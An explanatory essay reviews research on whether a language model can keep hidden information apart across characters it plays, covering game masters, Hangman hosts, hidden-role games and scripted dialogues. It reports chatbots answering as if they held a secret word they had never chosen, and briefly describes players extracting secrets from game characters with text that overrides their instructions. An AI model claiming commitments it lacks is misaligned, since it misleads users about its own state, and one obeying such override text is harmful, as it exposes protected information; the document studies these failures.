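# Can one language model keep hidden information apart across the characters it plays?

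## What does it mean to keep information apart between characters?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots, game characters and simulated survey respondents all rely on this ability. Developers often have a single model play several parts in the same scene. Suppose one model runs a murder mystery for one player, in which the master of a country house has died at dinner. The model speaks for the butler, who poisoned the wine, for the cook, who wasn't involved and doesn't know who was, and for a narrator, who describes the rooms. The player questions the servants and tries to name the killer. For the game to work, the butler has to lie, the cook's answers have to show no knowledge of who did it, and the narrator has to describe the dining room without drawing attention to the decanter.

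The *context* is the text a model reads when it writes a reply. It includes the player's questions, the earlier replies, and often instructions the player never sees, such as the designer's case notes on how the butler committed the crime. The *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they hold the model's general knowledge, such as what foxglove does to the heart. A *character* is any part the model speaks for, including a narrator, a survey respondent or a game host.

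A *partition* holds when each character's words and choices depend only on what that character could know. A *leak* occurs when information a character should not have affects its words or choices, or when a character reveals a secret it was told to keep. The cook should not know what was in the wine, so any effect of that fact on the cook's words or choices is a leak. The butler must know it to lie about the wine, but he leaks if he reveals it.

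Human players can easily keep the cook ignorant. Whoever plays the cook leaves the room while the designer briefs the butler, so nothing the cook says afterwards can depend on the briefing, and the player needs no self-control. A model that has the case notes in its context computes each new word from the whole context, even when it is playing the cook. An instruction such as "the cook does not know who did it" adds text to that context, which may change what the model does with the fact but doesn't remove it.

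Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and then asked them for a story. They attribute the difficulty of keeping the secret from influencing the story to the many small choices a story needs, such as a setting, a name or the next conflict. The secret is present during each choice, and models have little randomness of their own to mask its influence. A model playing a character is more like an actor who has read the whole script than a person who was never told the secret. Good actors play ignorance convincingly, and so do some models, but an actor can still let slip something the character doesn't know.

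### Where the hidden fact sits

In the mystery as described, the fact is in the context because the designer wrote it into the case notes. A system could in principle remove it before the model writes the cook's lines.

Facts in the weights are harder to keep from a character. Suppose the poison was foxglove and the designer wants a cook who has never heard that foxglove is dangerous. The designer has no line of text to delete, because the knowledge is in the model whichever character it plays. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated survey respondents who were told they had never heard of a particular real item, such as psyllium husk. The respondents were asked 96 times on each of two models whether they knew the item, and they never said they did. In a separate rating experiment under the same instruction, real items with a good record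 still scored about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. The gap is small, but the respondents' denials did not reveal it.

A hidden fact may also not exist yet. If the designer writes no case notes and asks the model to pick the killer itself and keep the choice secret, the model may reply that it has chosen. In an ordinary chat, it can say this without having chosen anyone. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same behavior in twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object does not commit to one. When the player gives up, it generates an object that fits the answers so far, and on another run it may generate a different one. Newer models often write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and the killer's name might appear there. But standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning between turns, as *LLMs Can't Play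 Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Baldelli and colleagues prove that such a model cannot guarantee both that the secret is still open and that its answers fit the secret. Suppose the conversation so far is compatible with either the butler or the cook being the killer, and the player asks a question whose correct answer depends on which it is. The model reads the same conversation whoever the killer is, so its probability of giving each answer is also the same, and it cannot be reliably right in both cases. Choosing at random does not help. Adding a *private working memory* to the context does help the uncommitted host. This is a note that the system stores between turns and shows to the model but not to the player. The cook's problem calls for removing text from the context instead.

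### How the developer sets up the scene

Developers request text from a model in separate calls, each with its own context. The mystery can run on one call or many, and each call can include more or less of the scene. A *full scene* is a context that includes everything, even what the speaking character cannot perceive. A *character view* is a context from which the system has removed whatever that character cannot perceive before the model reads it. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, built three versions of simulated social encounters that match the three main arrangements. In one scenario, a seller wants $100 for an antique chair and the buyer privately aims to pay $80.

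| Set-up | What the model reads before the cook speaks | Name in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One call writes all the parts | The case notes and every character's secrets; it writes the butler's lines in the same pass | SCRIPT |
| One call per character, full scene | An instruction to speak as the cook, with everyone's secrets still included | MINDREADERS |
| One call per character, character view | Only what the cook has seen, heard or been told | AGENTS |

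Running each character in a separate call does not by itself keep information apart. The cook may have her own prompt, and perhaps her own name in the program's code, but if her prompt and the butler's both contain the case notes, she has been given everything he has. Only the character view withholds information from a character, much as sending someone out of the room would.

Building a character view takes care because the cook may well have seen part of what happened. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, replaces each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In the cook's version of the crime, the butler might stand at the sideboard with his back to her. To write that version, a person or program has to work out what she could see from where she stood.

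A character view doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't help keep the cook ignorant of foxglove. It also doesn't stop the model from revealing the butler's secret while playing the butler, since the butler's own view has to include the crime.

### How a partition fails

The most obvious failure is for a character to state the hidden fact. In Zhang's opening example, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse, as if she understood Spanish like the model does.

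A character can also act on the fact without mentioning it, which a program that scans the dialogue for forbidden words would miss. The cook says nothing about poison, but when the player asks her to help look for evidence, she goes straight to the decanter. Zhang had characters played by four models choose between two places to search, A and B. When the experimenter moved the hidden object from B to A, the share of characters choosing A rose by 49 to 63 percentage points, although the characters had no way to learn of the move.

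The fact may instead influence the text without being stated. For example, the narrator may never accuse the butler but keep mentioning his gloves. In Holtzman and West's experiment, none of the stories contained the secret word. Yet when a second model was shown two stories and asked which one went with a given secret, it chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. One story whose secret word was "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant."

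The opposite failure is to withhold information that a character is free to share. Suppose the cook saw the butler carry the decanter upstairs at nine o'clock and can tell anyone who asks. A model with strict orders to guard the solution may have her deny seeing anything. No secret gets out, but the player loses a fair clue. The partition has still failed, because the cook's answers no longer depend on what she knows.

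A test therefore has to report more than leaks, because a model that answered every question with "I couldn't say" would leak nothing but play its characters badly. The test should also report *permitted use*, which is how often a character uses a fact it is allowed to know. Zhang had one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, filter the scene for itself before speaking as a character. It cut a remark down to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese, and permitted use fell from 86% to zero, which a count of leaks would not have shown. The two goals are compatible, since several proprietary models in the same study leaked almost nothing and still used permitted facts in about 99% of replies.

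Guessing can inflate the count. A cook may accuse the butler without using the case notes, because butlers in stories are often guilty. Zhang therefore runs every scene twice, with a different hidden fact each time, and uses mentions of the wrong fact to estimate guessing. The corrected measure is called *net use*.

### The human curse of knowledge

Zhang's title borrows the term "curse of knowledge" from psychology, where it means the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging someone who knows less. Teachers face it when they plan a lesson. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) studied it in four experiments with trivia questions. They describe people's own knowledge as consistently contaminating their estimates of what others know.

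The study closest to the cook's case is *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), by the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. They gave 155 Yale undergraduates a short picture story in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin and then rearranges the four containers, so that the red one now stands where the blue one had been. The students estimated, in percentages, how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. In every version Vicki believes the violin is in the blue container, so blue is always the best answer. The versions differed in what the students knew about the violin's new location. One group read that Denise had moved it to "another container", a second group that she had moved it to the red container, and a third that she had moved it to the purple one.

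Students who did not know where the violin was gave the red container a probability of 23% and the blue one 71%. Those who knew it was in the red container gave red 34% and blue 59%. Knowing that it was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge distorts their reasoning about a false belief, but only when there is a plausible reason for the other person to act on the truth. There was such a reason for the red container, because it stood in the violin's old spot.

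Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with 3,074 people. The effect of knowing was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt call this a failure to replicate because the 2007 study, with about 50 people per group, would have had roughly a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small. They also doubt that the effect matters much in daily life. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of ‘The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs’*, found no significant difference among 225 adults.

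*Replication of study ‘The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs’* (Abutto, 2023) also found none, with 374 people and averages of 24.0% and 20.5% for the red container. Pooling that study with the original and two other replications gave a difference of about 5 percentage points. Abutto calls this negligible, but its 95% interval, 1.4 to 8.5, excludes zero. The estimate is rough because one of the four results was reconstructed from incomplete figures.

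Farrar and Ostojić (2018) did find the bias in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, with an overall effect of 0.31 across three experiments and 1,308 participants. They count five earlier successful replications, four of which used Birch and Bloom's own task. Haskaraca, Proft and colleagues (2023), in *How robust are egocentric and altercentric interference effects in social cognition?*, used a related task and did not find the bias. In three online studies, adults marked where in a long sandbox someone would look for a buried object, and their own knowledge did not shift their answers towards the object's true position.

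The human effect on the violin task is probably real but smaller than the 2007 figures suggested. It also differs in size from the error in Zhang's open-weight models, whose characters used speech they could not understand or hear at 67 and 72 percentage points above the guessing rate. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since nobody asked the students to speak as Vicki. Still, the students who knew where the violin was assigned most of the probability to the blue container, the right answer, while many of the models' characters told the companion what was said.

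## Can a model that runs a game keep a secret from its players?

In a tabletop role-playing game such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, one person acts as the game master. The game master prepares a story, describes what the players' characters see, speaks for everyone they meet and decides what happens when they act. At the start, the players don't know which chest has a trap in it, why the innkeeper is lying or who the villain is, and much of the fun is in finding out.

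A model acting as game master needs the secret in its context, because every description it gives must be consistent with the hidden facts without revealing them too early. A designer can't remove the information about the villain from that context, because the model also has to play the villain.

### Game masters with a prepared plot

*Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) names *AI Dungeon* as one of the first notable games run by a language model. It used a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to continue the story from whatever the player typed. Such a game has little hidden information to reveal, since the model makes up the plot as it goes. The survey also describes an early problem with invented facts in CALYPSO, a set of tools for human game masters that used GPT-3. The model sometimes added harmless details, such as the shape of a monster's eyes,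 and sometimes gave wings to a creature that has none in the official rules.

Newer systems prepare a plot and store part of the game outside the model. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic game master for short adventures of three rooms. A program draws the map. Each square can hold a note about what happened there, such as a broken object, and the program adds the note to the model's context only when a player comes near. This was meant to save space, but it could also protect secrets, because the model can't give away a trapdoor if the note about it isn't in the context. The plot isn't protected this way, because the context includes a summary of it while the players explore, along with the last three phases of play. Any twist in the summary is therefore in the context from the first room.

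The same model also chooses the enemies' actions, and before each choice it reads the health points and statistics of the players' characters. A goblin that attacks the weakest fighter may therefore be acting on information the goblin could not have. The nine experienced players who tried the system all found the enemies' choices credible or fairly credible, so any such leaks did not spoil the fights.

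The players were less happy with other parts of the game. Eight of the nine reported strange behavior, and six said that the narration tended not to match the map. Seven answered "rather no" when asked about interesting surprises or twists. The questionnaire had no question about spoilers, so they could have answered this way either because the plots were dull or because the game revealed things too early.

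In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a narrator keeps to a prepared plot. They turned the synopses of 100 films into games, each with a list of facts that hold at the start, a list of plot steps and a set of rules, for example that a betrayal must come after an alliance. The model under test narrates, and a second model plays a difficult player who sees only what the character could see. Separate calls to the second model check every reply. The game stops at the first confirmed conflict, when the narrator has met all the story's goals, or after 100 turns.

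GPT-5.2, the best narrator, had 42% of its games still running after 20 turns. The most common failure was contradicting an established fact, which happened in 40% of GPT-5.2's games and 68% of Qwen3-235B's. In the *Alien* game, for example, the captain was on the bridge and then in a doorway, with no explanation of how he got there. Narrators broke a plot rule in 24% to 54% of games, depending on the model.

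Some of these failures were premature reveals. In the *Toy Story* game, one entry in the list of facts was that Woody did not yet know about Buzz Lightyear. The narrator wrote that no sight or sound revealed "the presence of Buzz Lightyear", which told the player that someone of that name was coming. In the *Halloween* game, a rule barred Laurie from becoming aware of Michael before his escape, but the narrator had her call out "Michael... Is that you?" In both cases, the text meant to protect the secret had put the name into the narrator's context. A designer could avoid this by keeping such rules in the checking program and out of the narrator's prompt.

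That would not stop every early reveal. In the game based on *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used the hero's famous line about snakes while the hero was still in the opening temple, long before the scene that should reveal his fear. The line is so well known that the model could have reproduced it from its training. An original story would be less prone to this kind of leak than an adaptation.

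Ma and colleagues count premature reveals together with other conflicts, so their rates do not show how often a narrator spoils a plot. GPT-4o-mini broke plot rules in 26% of games with a difficult player and 9% with a cooperative one. Its rate of contradicting facts hardly changed, at 60% and 56%. Pressure from the player seems to cause most of the broken rules, but the narrator contradicts facts even without it.

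Adding the HiAgent memory system to GPT-4o-mini reduced violations of the plot rules further, from 26% to 4%. But the narrator ignored or overrode the player's action in 38% of games, up from 13%. A narrator that keeps its secrets by not responding to the player spoils the game. Ma and colleagues suggest that the memory system's summaries leave out details of what the player did.

Ma and colleagues also had a human narrate the *Iron Man* game against the same kind of player. In one session, the human handled all 19 of the player's actions, reached all 13 plot steps and caused no conflict. In another, meant to last as long as possible, the human completed all 100 turns without a conflict and reached five of the steps. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in that game but completed only one step. Two sessions on one film are weak evidence about people in general, but they show that the task is possible.

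Players may also try to extract the secret. In *Gandalf*, a game that Gallotta and colleagues describe, the player has to trick a model into revealing a password, and at harder levels the model checks its reply for the password before sending it. Players can try the same thing in games that aren't built around it. According to *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* (2025), a game character can disclose secret information even when its instructions explicitly forbid it, if the player types text designed to override those instructions.

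### A secret the model never wrote down

In all these games the secret was in the designer's notes, but hangman usually has no notes. The host thinks of a word, draws a blank for each letter and fills in the letters the player guesses correctly. A chatbot can draw the blanks without having chosen a word, just as it can claim to have picked a killer when it hasn't.

Baldelli and colleagues call games of this kind *private-state interactive tasks*. Before the first turn, the host must privately choose a secret *s* from a set *D* of possible secrets. A fixed rule then uses the secret, the conversation so far and the current question to determine the one correct reply. In Hangman, *D* is the dictionary, and the correct reply gives the positions of the guessed letter in the word, if it appears at all.

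They describe the ordinary chatbot as a *public-only chat agent*, meaning that its reply depends only on the visible conversation and possibly chance. The agent draws its reply from a probability distribution π(reply | *H*, *x*), where *H* is the conversation so far and *x* is the player's new message. The model's weights determine π, which is the same in every game.

The theorem concerns two properties that a good host should have:

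- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules of the game settle the answer, at least two secrets fit the visible conversation.
- *Hidden-state consistency*: there is some fixed secret for which every reply of the host is correct.

No public-only agent can guarantee both, as the choice between the butler and the cook showed. We can follow the proof step by step with a dictionary of only two words, "cat" and "car". The player has guessed C and A, and the host has written "c a _", so both words still fit. Now the player guesses T.

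1. If the secret is "cat", the host must say yes and fill in the T.
2. If the secret is "car", the host must say no.
3. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent says yes with the same probability *p* in both.
4. The first case requires *p* = 1 and the second requires *p* = 0, and no number is both.

The host could write the word into the conversation, which would make the two cases differ, but then the player could read it.

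### What the proof rules out

The argument is sound for a host that might have either word in mind. But the definition of consistency requires only that the replies fit *some* fixed secret, and a model can do this without memory if its weights always lead it to the same word.

A model could play every game with "cat" and always reply correctly for that word. After the guesses C and A, the visible conversation fits both "cat" and "car", so it does not determine the secret, but the model still says yes to T with probability 1. This model has both properties. The proof fails where it assumes that the true secret could be either word, because this model never has "car".

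A host could even vary its word without the theorem applying, by computing the word from the player's opening message. The message stays in the conversation, so the model could compute the same word again at each turn. The theorem therefore needs the extra condition that the secret must vary between games with the same visible conversation. This condition holds for a host that is meant to choose at random, and for a simulated patient that should have a different illness for each student who opens with the same question.

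A fixed word is also a poor secret, since anyone who has played once knows it. Real models lean toward particular words. When Baldelli and colleagues collected the secrets that models revealed, GPT-OSS-120B named "planet" more than any other word, GPT-OSS-20B favored "python", and Qwen3-235B favored "apple". These preferences were strong but not absolute, so a player can make a good first guess, but the host is still unreliable.

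The proof also does not establish whether a player could notice that the model has no secret word. An honest host who tosses a coin to choose between "cat" and "car" says yes to T in half of all games. A model that has not chosen a word but says yes with probability one half produces the same conversations equally often, so nobody could tell the two hosts apart from the transcript of one game. The same can be true with a full dictionary, if at each guess the model gives every answer with the probability that the remaining words imply.

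Such a model would still not have chosen a word before the player guessed. That may not matter in casual Hangman, but it matters more in a murder mystery, where the clues from the first hour should point to the killer. They can't if the model picks the killer only when the player makes an accusation. To tell whether the model chose in advance, an experimenter has to go back to the same point in the conversation and ask again.

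### Hangman and the simulated patient

Baldelli and colleagues tested models as hosts by having a simple program play against them. After four turns, the program copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, it asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of five others, it asked about one candidate word, such as "Is the secret word 'planet'?" The candidates were the revealed word and four others chosen to fit everything the player had learned. The model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four. It failed if it had already given the word away.

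In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and the program asked about symptoms, as a medical student might. Four open-weight models did both tasks, with 50 conversations for each combination of task, model and memory design. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed.

| Task and memory | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
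| Hangman, no private memory | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, hidden reasoning retained | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Patient, no private memory | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Patient, hidden reasoning retained | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Patient, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The private note in the table is the most successful of several designs. It is a short text with sections for goals, facts and current thoughts. In one game, the facts section contained only the word "puzzle", marked as the secret. After every reply, a separate call to the model rewrites the note. When the model had to decide whether to update the same kind of note, its Hangman scores were lower, between 12% and 78%.

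Four existing memory systems did not solve the problem, scoring between 0% and 14% in Hangman, about the same as a model with no private memory. These systems store and look up what the participants have said. One of them, Mem0, had recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter H, but not the secret word, because the host had never said it.

Mem0 did better with GPT-OSS-120B as the patient, at 50%. This may be partly because that model strongly favored sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and a model that keeps choosing the same illness can be consistent without remembering its earlier choice.

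The models failed in different ways:

- In *over-confirmation*, the host says yes to the word it revealed and also to at least one other. GPT-OSS-120B often did this in Hangman.
- In *state substitution*, the host denies the word it revealed and confirms a different one.
- In *all denial*, the host says no to every candidate, including its own word. GPT-OSS-20B usually did this, and so did GPT-OSS-120B as the patient.
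- In *leakage*, the host names the secret before the test begins. Qwen3-32B had a strong tendency to do this as the patient.

Leakage probably explains why Qwen3-32B scored only 18% with a private note and 16% with its reasoning retained. A host that remembers the diagnosis can still announce it. Baldelli and colleagues attribute this leakage to training that rewards openness and helpfulness, but they did not test that explanation.

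The timing of the test made little difference. Baldelli and colleagues moved the branching point to two, six and eight turns in GPT-OSS-120B's Hangman games. Across all the branching points, the model passed 8% to 18% of the time without private memory and 96% to 98% with the note.

In Hangman, retaining the hidden reasoning works about as well as the note, but the model has to reread all its earlier reasoning at each turn. This took roughly ten times as much text as the note, which usually stayed under 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

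On November 25, 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played a short game of Hangman with three commercial products: ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. All three answered a guess as if they had a word, and all three later admitted that they didn't. The admissions are weak evidence, because the researchers had asked each chatbot to be completely honest and to admit it if it could not see the word.

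Gemini's case is clearer because the product displays a summary of the model's reasoning. In the first turn, the model chose "GALAXY". It had not retained that word by the second turn, when the player asked about the letter A. The summary now gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A.

The chatbots also proposed remedies. Gemini offered to print a hash, a code computed from the word, so that the player could check later that the word had not changed. The hash would allow that check, but the player could also cheat by having a computer hash every word in a dictionary until one matched. The model can't readily recover the word from the hash without tools, so it would still need somewhere to store the word. ChatGPT suggested writing the word into the chat behind spoiler formatting. That would work as a memory, but the word would stay secret only if the player didn't look.

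These products have changed since November 2025, so a test from then can't establish whether they now carry hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. A player can run a rough version of the branching test by regenerating the chatbot's reply to "What was the word?" several times. Different words would show that the chatbot had no fixed word. Getting the same word each time would be weaker evidence that it had one, since the model could simply be likely to produce that word.

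### How much to reveal in hidden-role games

In some games, players learn their secrets at the start and can easily remember them. The difficulty is sharing enough with allies without informing an opponent. A program can help by giving each player a separate context. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) describes a system that gives the murderer and the innocent players different prompts. *Verbal Werewolf* (2025) describes a version of the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Its program shows the list of werewolves only to the werewolves. With separate contexts, a secret can reach an opponent only through what the players say and do.

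The Chameleon is a simple game of this type. Everyone sees a list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. The players take turns giving one-word clues, then vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick the wrong player, or if they pick the right one but the chameleon then guesses the secret word. When the secret is "lemon" in a list of fruits, "sour" shows that a player knows the word but also helps the chameleon guess it, while "food" does neither because it fits every word on the list.

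In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) worked out how well the informed players could do, assuming that these players agree on a strategy beforehand and that the chameleon knows it. *N* is the number of players and *K* is the number of words on the list.

The informed players could ignore the secret, give meaningless clues and always vote for whoever spoke first. In a game with *N* players and *K* possible words, that player is the chameleon with probability 1/*N*, and a chameleon with no information guesses the word wrong with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*. With four players and 16 words, the informed players would win 1/4 × 15/16 of their games, or 23%.

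Clues that are only slightly informative don't improve much on this. Suppose that the clues for any two words have similar probability distributions, with a difference of at most α (measured by a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then there is a strategy for the chameleon that limits the informed players to

1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) × √((*K* − 1)α/*K*).

When α is small, this is close to 1/*N*, because the vote is little better than a random pick. When clues differ sharply between words, each one gives the chameleon more evidence, so the informed players' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

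A better strategy rules out a few words at a time. With four players and 15 words, the first player's clue leaves 12 words possible, the second leaves 9, the third 6 and the last 3. An informed player always keeps the secret among them and picks the others at random. The chameleon has to rule out words too, and if it removes the secret, the others recognize it and give no further information. When *K* = *l*(*N* + 1) for a whole number *l*, the informed players win with probability at least

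((ln(*N* + 1) + 0.4)/*N*) × ((*l* − 1)/*l*).

For four players and 15 words, this comes to about 33%. The strategy needs a shared code for which words each clue rules out, and the models in the experiment had no chance to agree on one. The 23% from meaningless clues is the more reasonable standard, although it also requires the players to agree on how to vote.

The models fell far short of it. Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games for each pairing of models, with four players, 16 words and no discussion before the vote. When GPT-5 played every part, the informed players caught the chameleon in 64% of games but won none, because the chameleon guessed the secret word every time it was caught. Five other models, each playing against a copy of itself, won 2% to 11% of games as the informed players.

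In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the chameleon could guess the secret about 85% of the time from the first informed player's clue alone, and about 95% of the time from all the clues. Later clues gave away less, which suggests that the model adjusted once the secret was almost revealed.

Instructions to be cryptic helped only a little. When Llama 3.1 70B played the chameleon and was caught, it guessed the secret in 86% of games, and in 68% when the other players were told to conceal more. Karabag and colleagues then used a technique called steering, in which they compared the model's internal values under instructions to reveal much and to reveal little, and added the difference to those values during play. This reduced the chameleon's success rate to 48%.

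However, steering raised the informed players' win rate only from 6% to 11%. Their clues became vaguer for everyone, and they caught the chameleon in 21% of games, down from 44%. Qwen3-32B's win rate rose from 11% to 18%, with almost no change in how often it caught the chameleon. Both win rates are still below 23%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) is newer, but its methods are more recent than its ten models, the strongest of which were GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o. It adds a discussion before the vote. Five of the ten models gave the secret word itself as their clue in at least some games. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game.

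GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never made that mistake, but they named the word later, during the discussion, in 70% and 96% of their games respectively. In one game, the informed players gave suitably indirect clues for "rugby", and then one of them named the sport while explaining what the clues had in common. A caught chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games where someone had named it, and in 15% of the others.

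The prompt may have contributed to this failure. It listed the chameleon among the players in the discussion but did not warn the informed players that the chameleon would read their messages. People at a table would know they were being overheard because the chameleon is sitting with them, but the models had to infer it from the rules. A prompt that stated this explicitly might produce fewer disclosures.

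Results in Spyfall were similar. In this game everyone except a spy knows a shared location, and the players question one another to find the spy. Six of the ten models named the location in 19% to 82% of their games as informed players. The range was 11% to 78% when He and colleagues excluded games in which the spy had named it first.

General knowledge was a poor predictor of which models would keep the secret. He and colleagues compared secret-keeping in the two games with scores on other tests. The correlation with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning, was between 0.34 and 0.51. The correlation with FANToM, which tests whether a model can tell what each participant in a conversation knows, was 0.85 for the clues in The Chameleon and 0.91 for Spyfall. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern fits the rugby game, in which the player understood the clues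 and overlooked who was listening.

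## What changes when one model writes every part of a conversation?

In the hidden-role games, each player had a separate context, and players revealed secrets only through what they said. A developer who wants a conversation between two characters can more simply have one model write all of it, with both characters' private aims in its context. Zhou and colleagues measured how this changes the conversation by running the same encounters in the three set-ups from the opening section: SCRIPT (one writer), AGENTS (separate players with character views) and MINDREADERS (separate players with the full scene).

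### Knowledge and joint authorship

The encounters come from Sotopia, a simulation environment with 40 characters and 90 scenarios. Each character has a background, a secret and a private goal for the scene. A script could have up to 20 turns.

In SCRIPT, unlike in AGENTS, a single writer produces both characters' lines and knows both goals. If scripts turn out better, each character's lines may be drawing on the other's goal, or the writer, having no stake in either side, may be steering both characters toward a happy ending. MINDREADERS adds the knowledge but keeps the writers separate. Comparing it with AGENTS therefore measures the effect of knowledge, and comparing it with SCRIPT measures the effect of joint authorship.

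*SPASM* (2026) proves that, for a fixed model, writing a dialogue in one pass is a special case of writing it role by role. The model produces turn *x*ₜ with probability P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; λ), where λ stands for the weights, the sampling settings and the prompt. If both roles use the same λ, each turn has the same probability as in the single pass. Joint authorship therefore doesn't depend on how many calls the program makes. SCRIPT differs from MINDREADERS in using a prompt to write a script about two people rather than a prompt to pursue one person's goal.

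Zhou and colleagues ran 450 simulations for each model in each set-up, with five pairs of characters per scenario. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both from 2023 and long since superseded. GPT-4 scored the finished conversations from 0 to 10 on how well the characters achieved their goals.

| Average goal score | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, all scenarios | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
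| GPT-3.5, all scenarios | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| GPT-3.5, finding a mutual friend | 5.86 | close to SCRIPT | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5, bargaining | 2.73 | well below SCRIPT | 7.75 |

The study's appendix lists the scores for the two tasks in cells that don't match the study's text. The scores match the text only when read in sequence, which gives the values in the last two rows.

Scripts scored highest with both models, but knowledge explains more of their lead with Mixtral. It accounts for 0.81 points of Mixtral's 0.91-point gap between AGENTS and SCRIPT, but only 0.50 points of GPT-3.5's 1.49-point gap.

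In the mutual-friends task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they know someone in common. Donovan and Benjamin each have a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. In one script, Donovan asks almost at once, "Speaking of friends, do you know Jacob?" Someone choosing at random from Donovan's list would pick Jacob first one time in five. On average, the shared name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in SCRIPT and 39% of the way through in AGENTS. It also came up early in MINDREADERS, so knowing the hidden information is enough by itself to produce the early guess.

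In bargaining, knowing the other side's limit doesn't guarantee a sale. The two players still want different prices, and a seller who learns the most a buyer will pay has a reason to hold out for it. A model that writes the whole script isn't bargaining for either side. The scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the AGENTS conversations, which often ended without one because a character walked away when agreement looked unlikely.

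The study has no human bargainers for comparison, so 94% could be too high and 30% too low. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) compared simulations with human behavior in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Separate GPT-4 agents behaved consistently with human players in 87.5% of simulations, compared with 50% for a single GPT-4 playing both sides. The separate agents also used a design adapted from an earlier simulation, so separation may not explain the whole difference.

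### A leak in the price

GPT-4 also scored how well the characters kept their secrets, and Zhou and colleagues found no consistent trend. GPT-3.5's scripts scored slightly worse than its separate agents, while Mixtral's scored slightly better. This kind of score measures disclosures, so Donovan's question about Jacob would not lower it, because he discloses nothing about Benjamin by asking.

A leak can be even harder to spot in bargaining. Suppose a seller lists a chair at $100 but would accept $70, and the buyer would pay up to $76. In the script, the buyer offers $65, the seller asks for $85, the buyer points out a scratched leg, and they agree on $73. A real buyer and seller could say all of these lines, and neither character states a limit, so a search of the dialogue for "$70" or "$76" would find nothing. But $73 is exactly halfway between the two limits, and neither character could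 have aimed for the midpoint, because each knew only one limit.

A single deal at $73 could be a coincidence. An experimenter could test this by lowering the seller's private minimum to $50, leaving the buyer's instructions unchanged, and generating many scripts of each version. Deals close to $63, the new midpoint, would suggest a leak but not prove it, because a real seller with a lower minimum would also concede sooner, which lowers the price without any leak.

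The buyer's opening offer is better evidence. If the buyer speaks first, the seller has given no hint of the lower minimum, so a drop in the average opening offer from $65 to $50 can only come from the seller's private instructions. With a character view, the buyer's context is the same in both versions, so such a drop could happen only by chance. Zhou and colleagues counted deals, not prices, so their results do not show whether the scripts leaked in this way.

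### Training on scripts

Graduate students who compared pairs of conversations also found the scripts substantially more natural than the exchanges between separate agents, which were wordy and repetitive. This made scripts look like good training material, so Zhou and colleagues wrote 269 new scenarios, had GPT-3.5 generate scripts for them, and trained GPT-3.5 on the 1,252 usable episodes.

For training, each script was cut into single replies. The model learned to produce a reply *r* with probability p(*r* | *i*, *c*, *g*, *h*), where *i* is the instruction to play a certain character, *c* is the scene, *g* is that character's own goal and *h* is the conversation so far. The other character's goal is missing, although the model that wrote the reply had read it. The training examples therefore contain many replies that correctly guess the other character's goal without the information needed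 to infer it.

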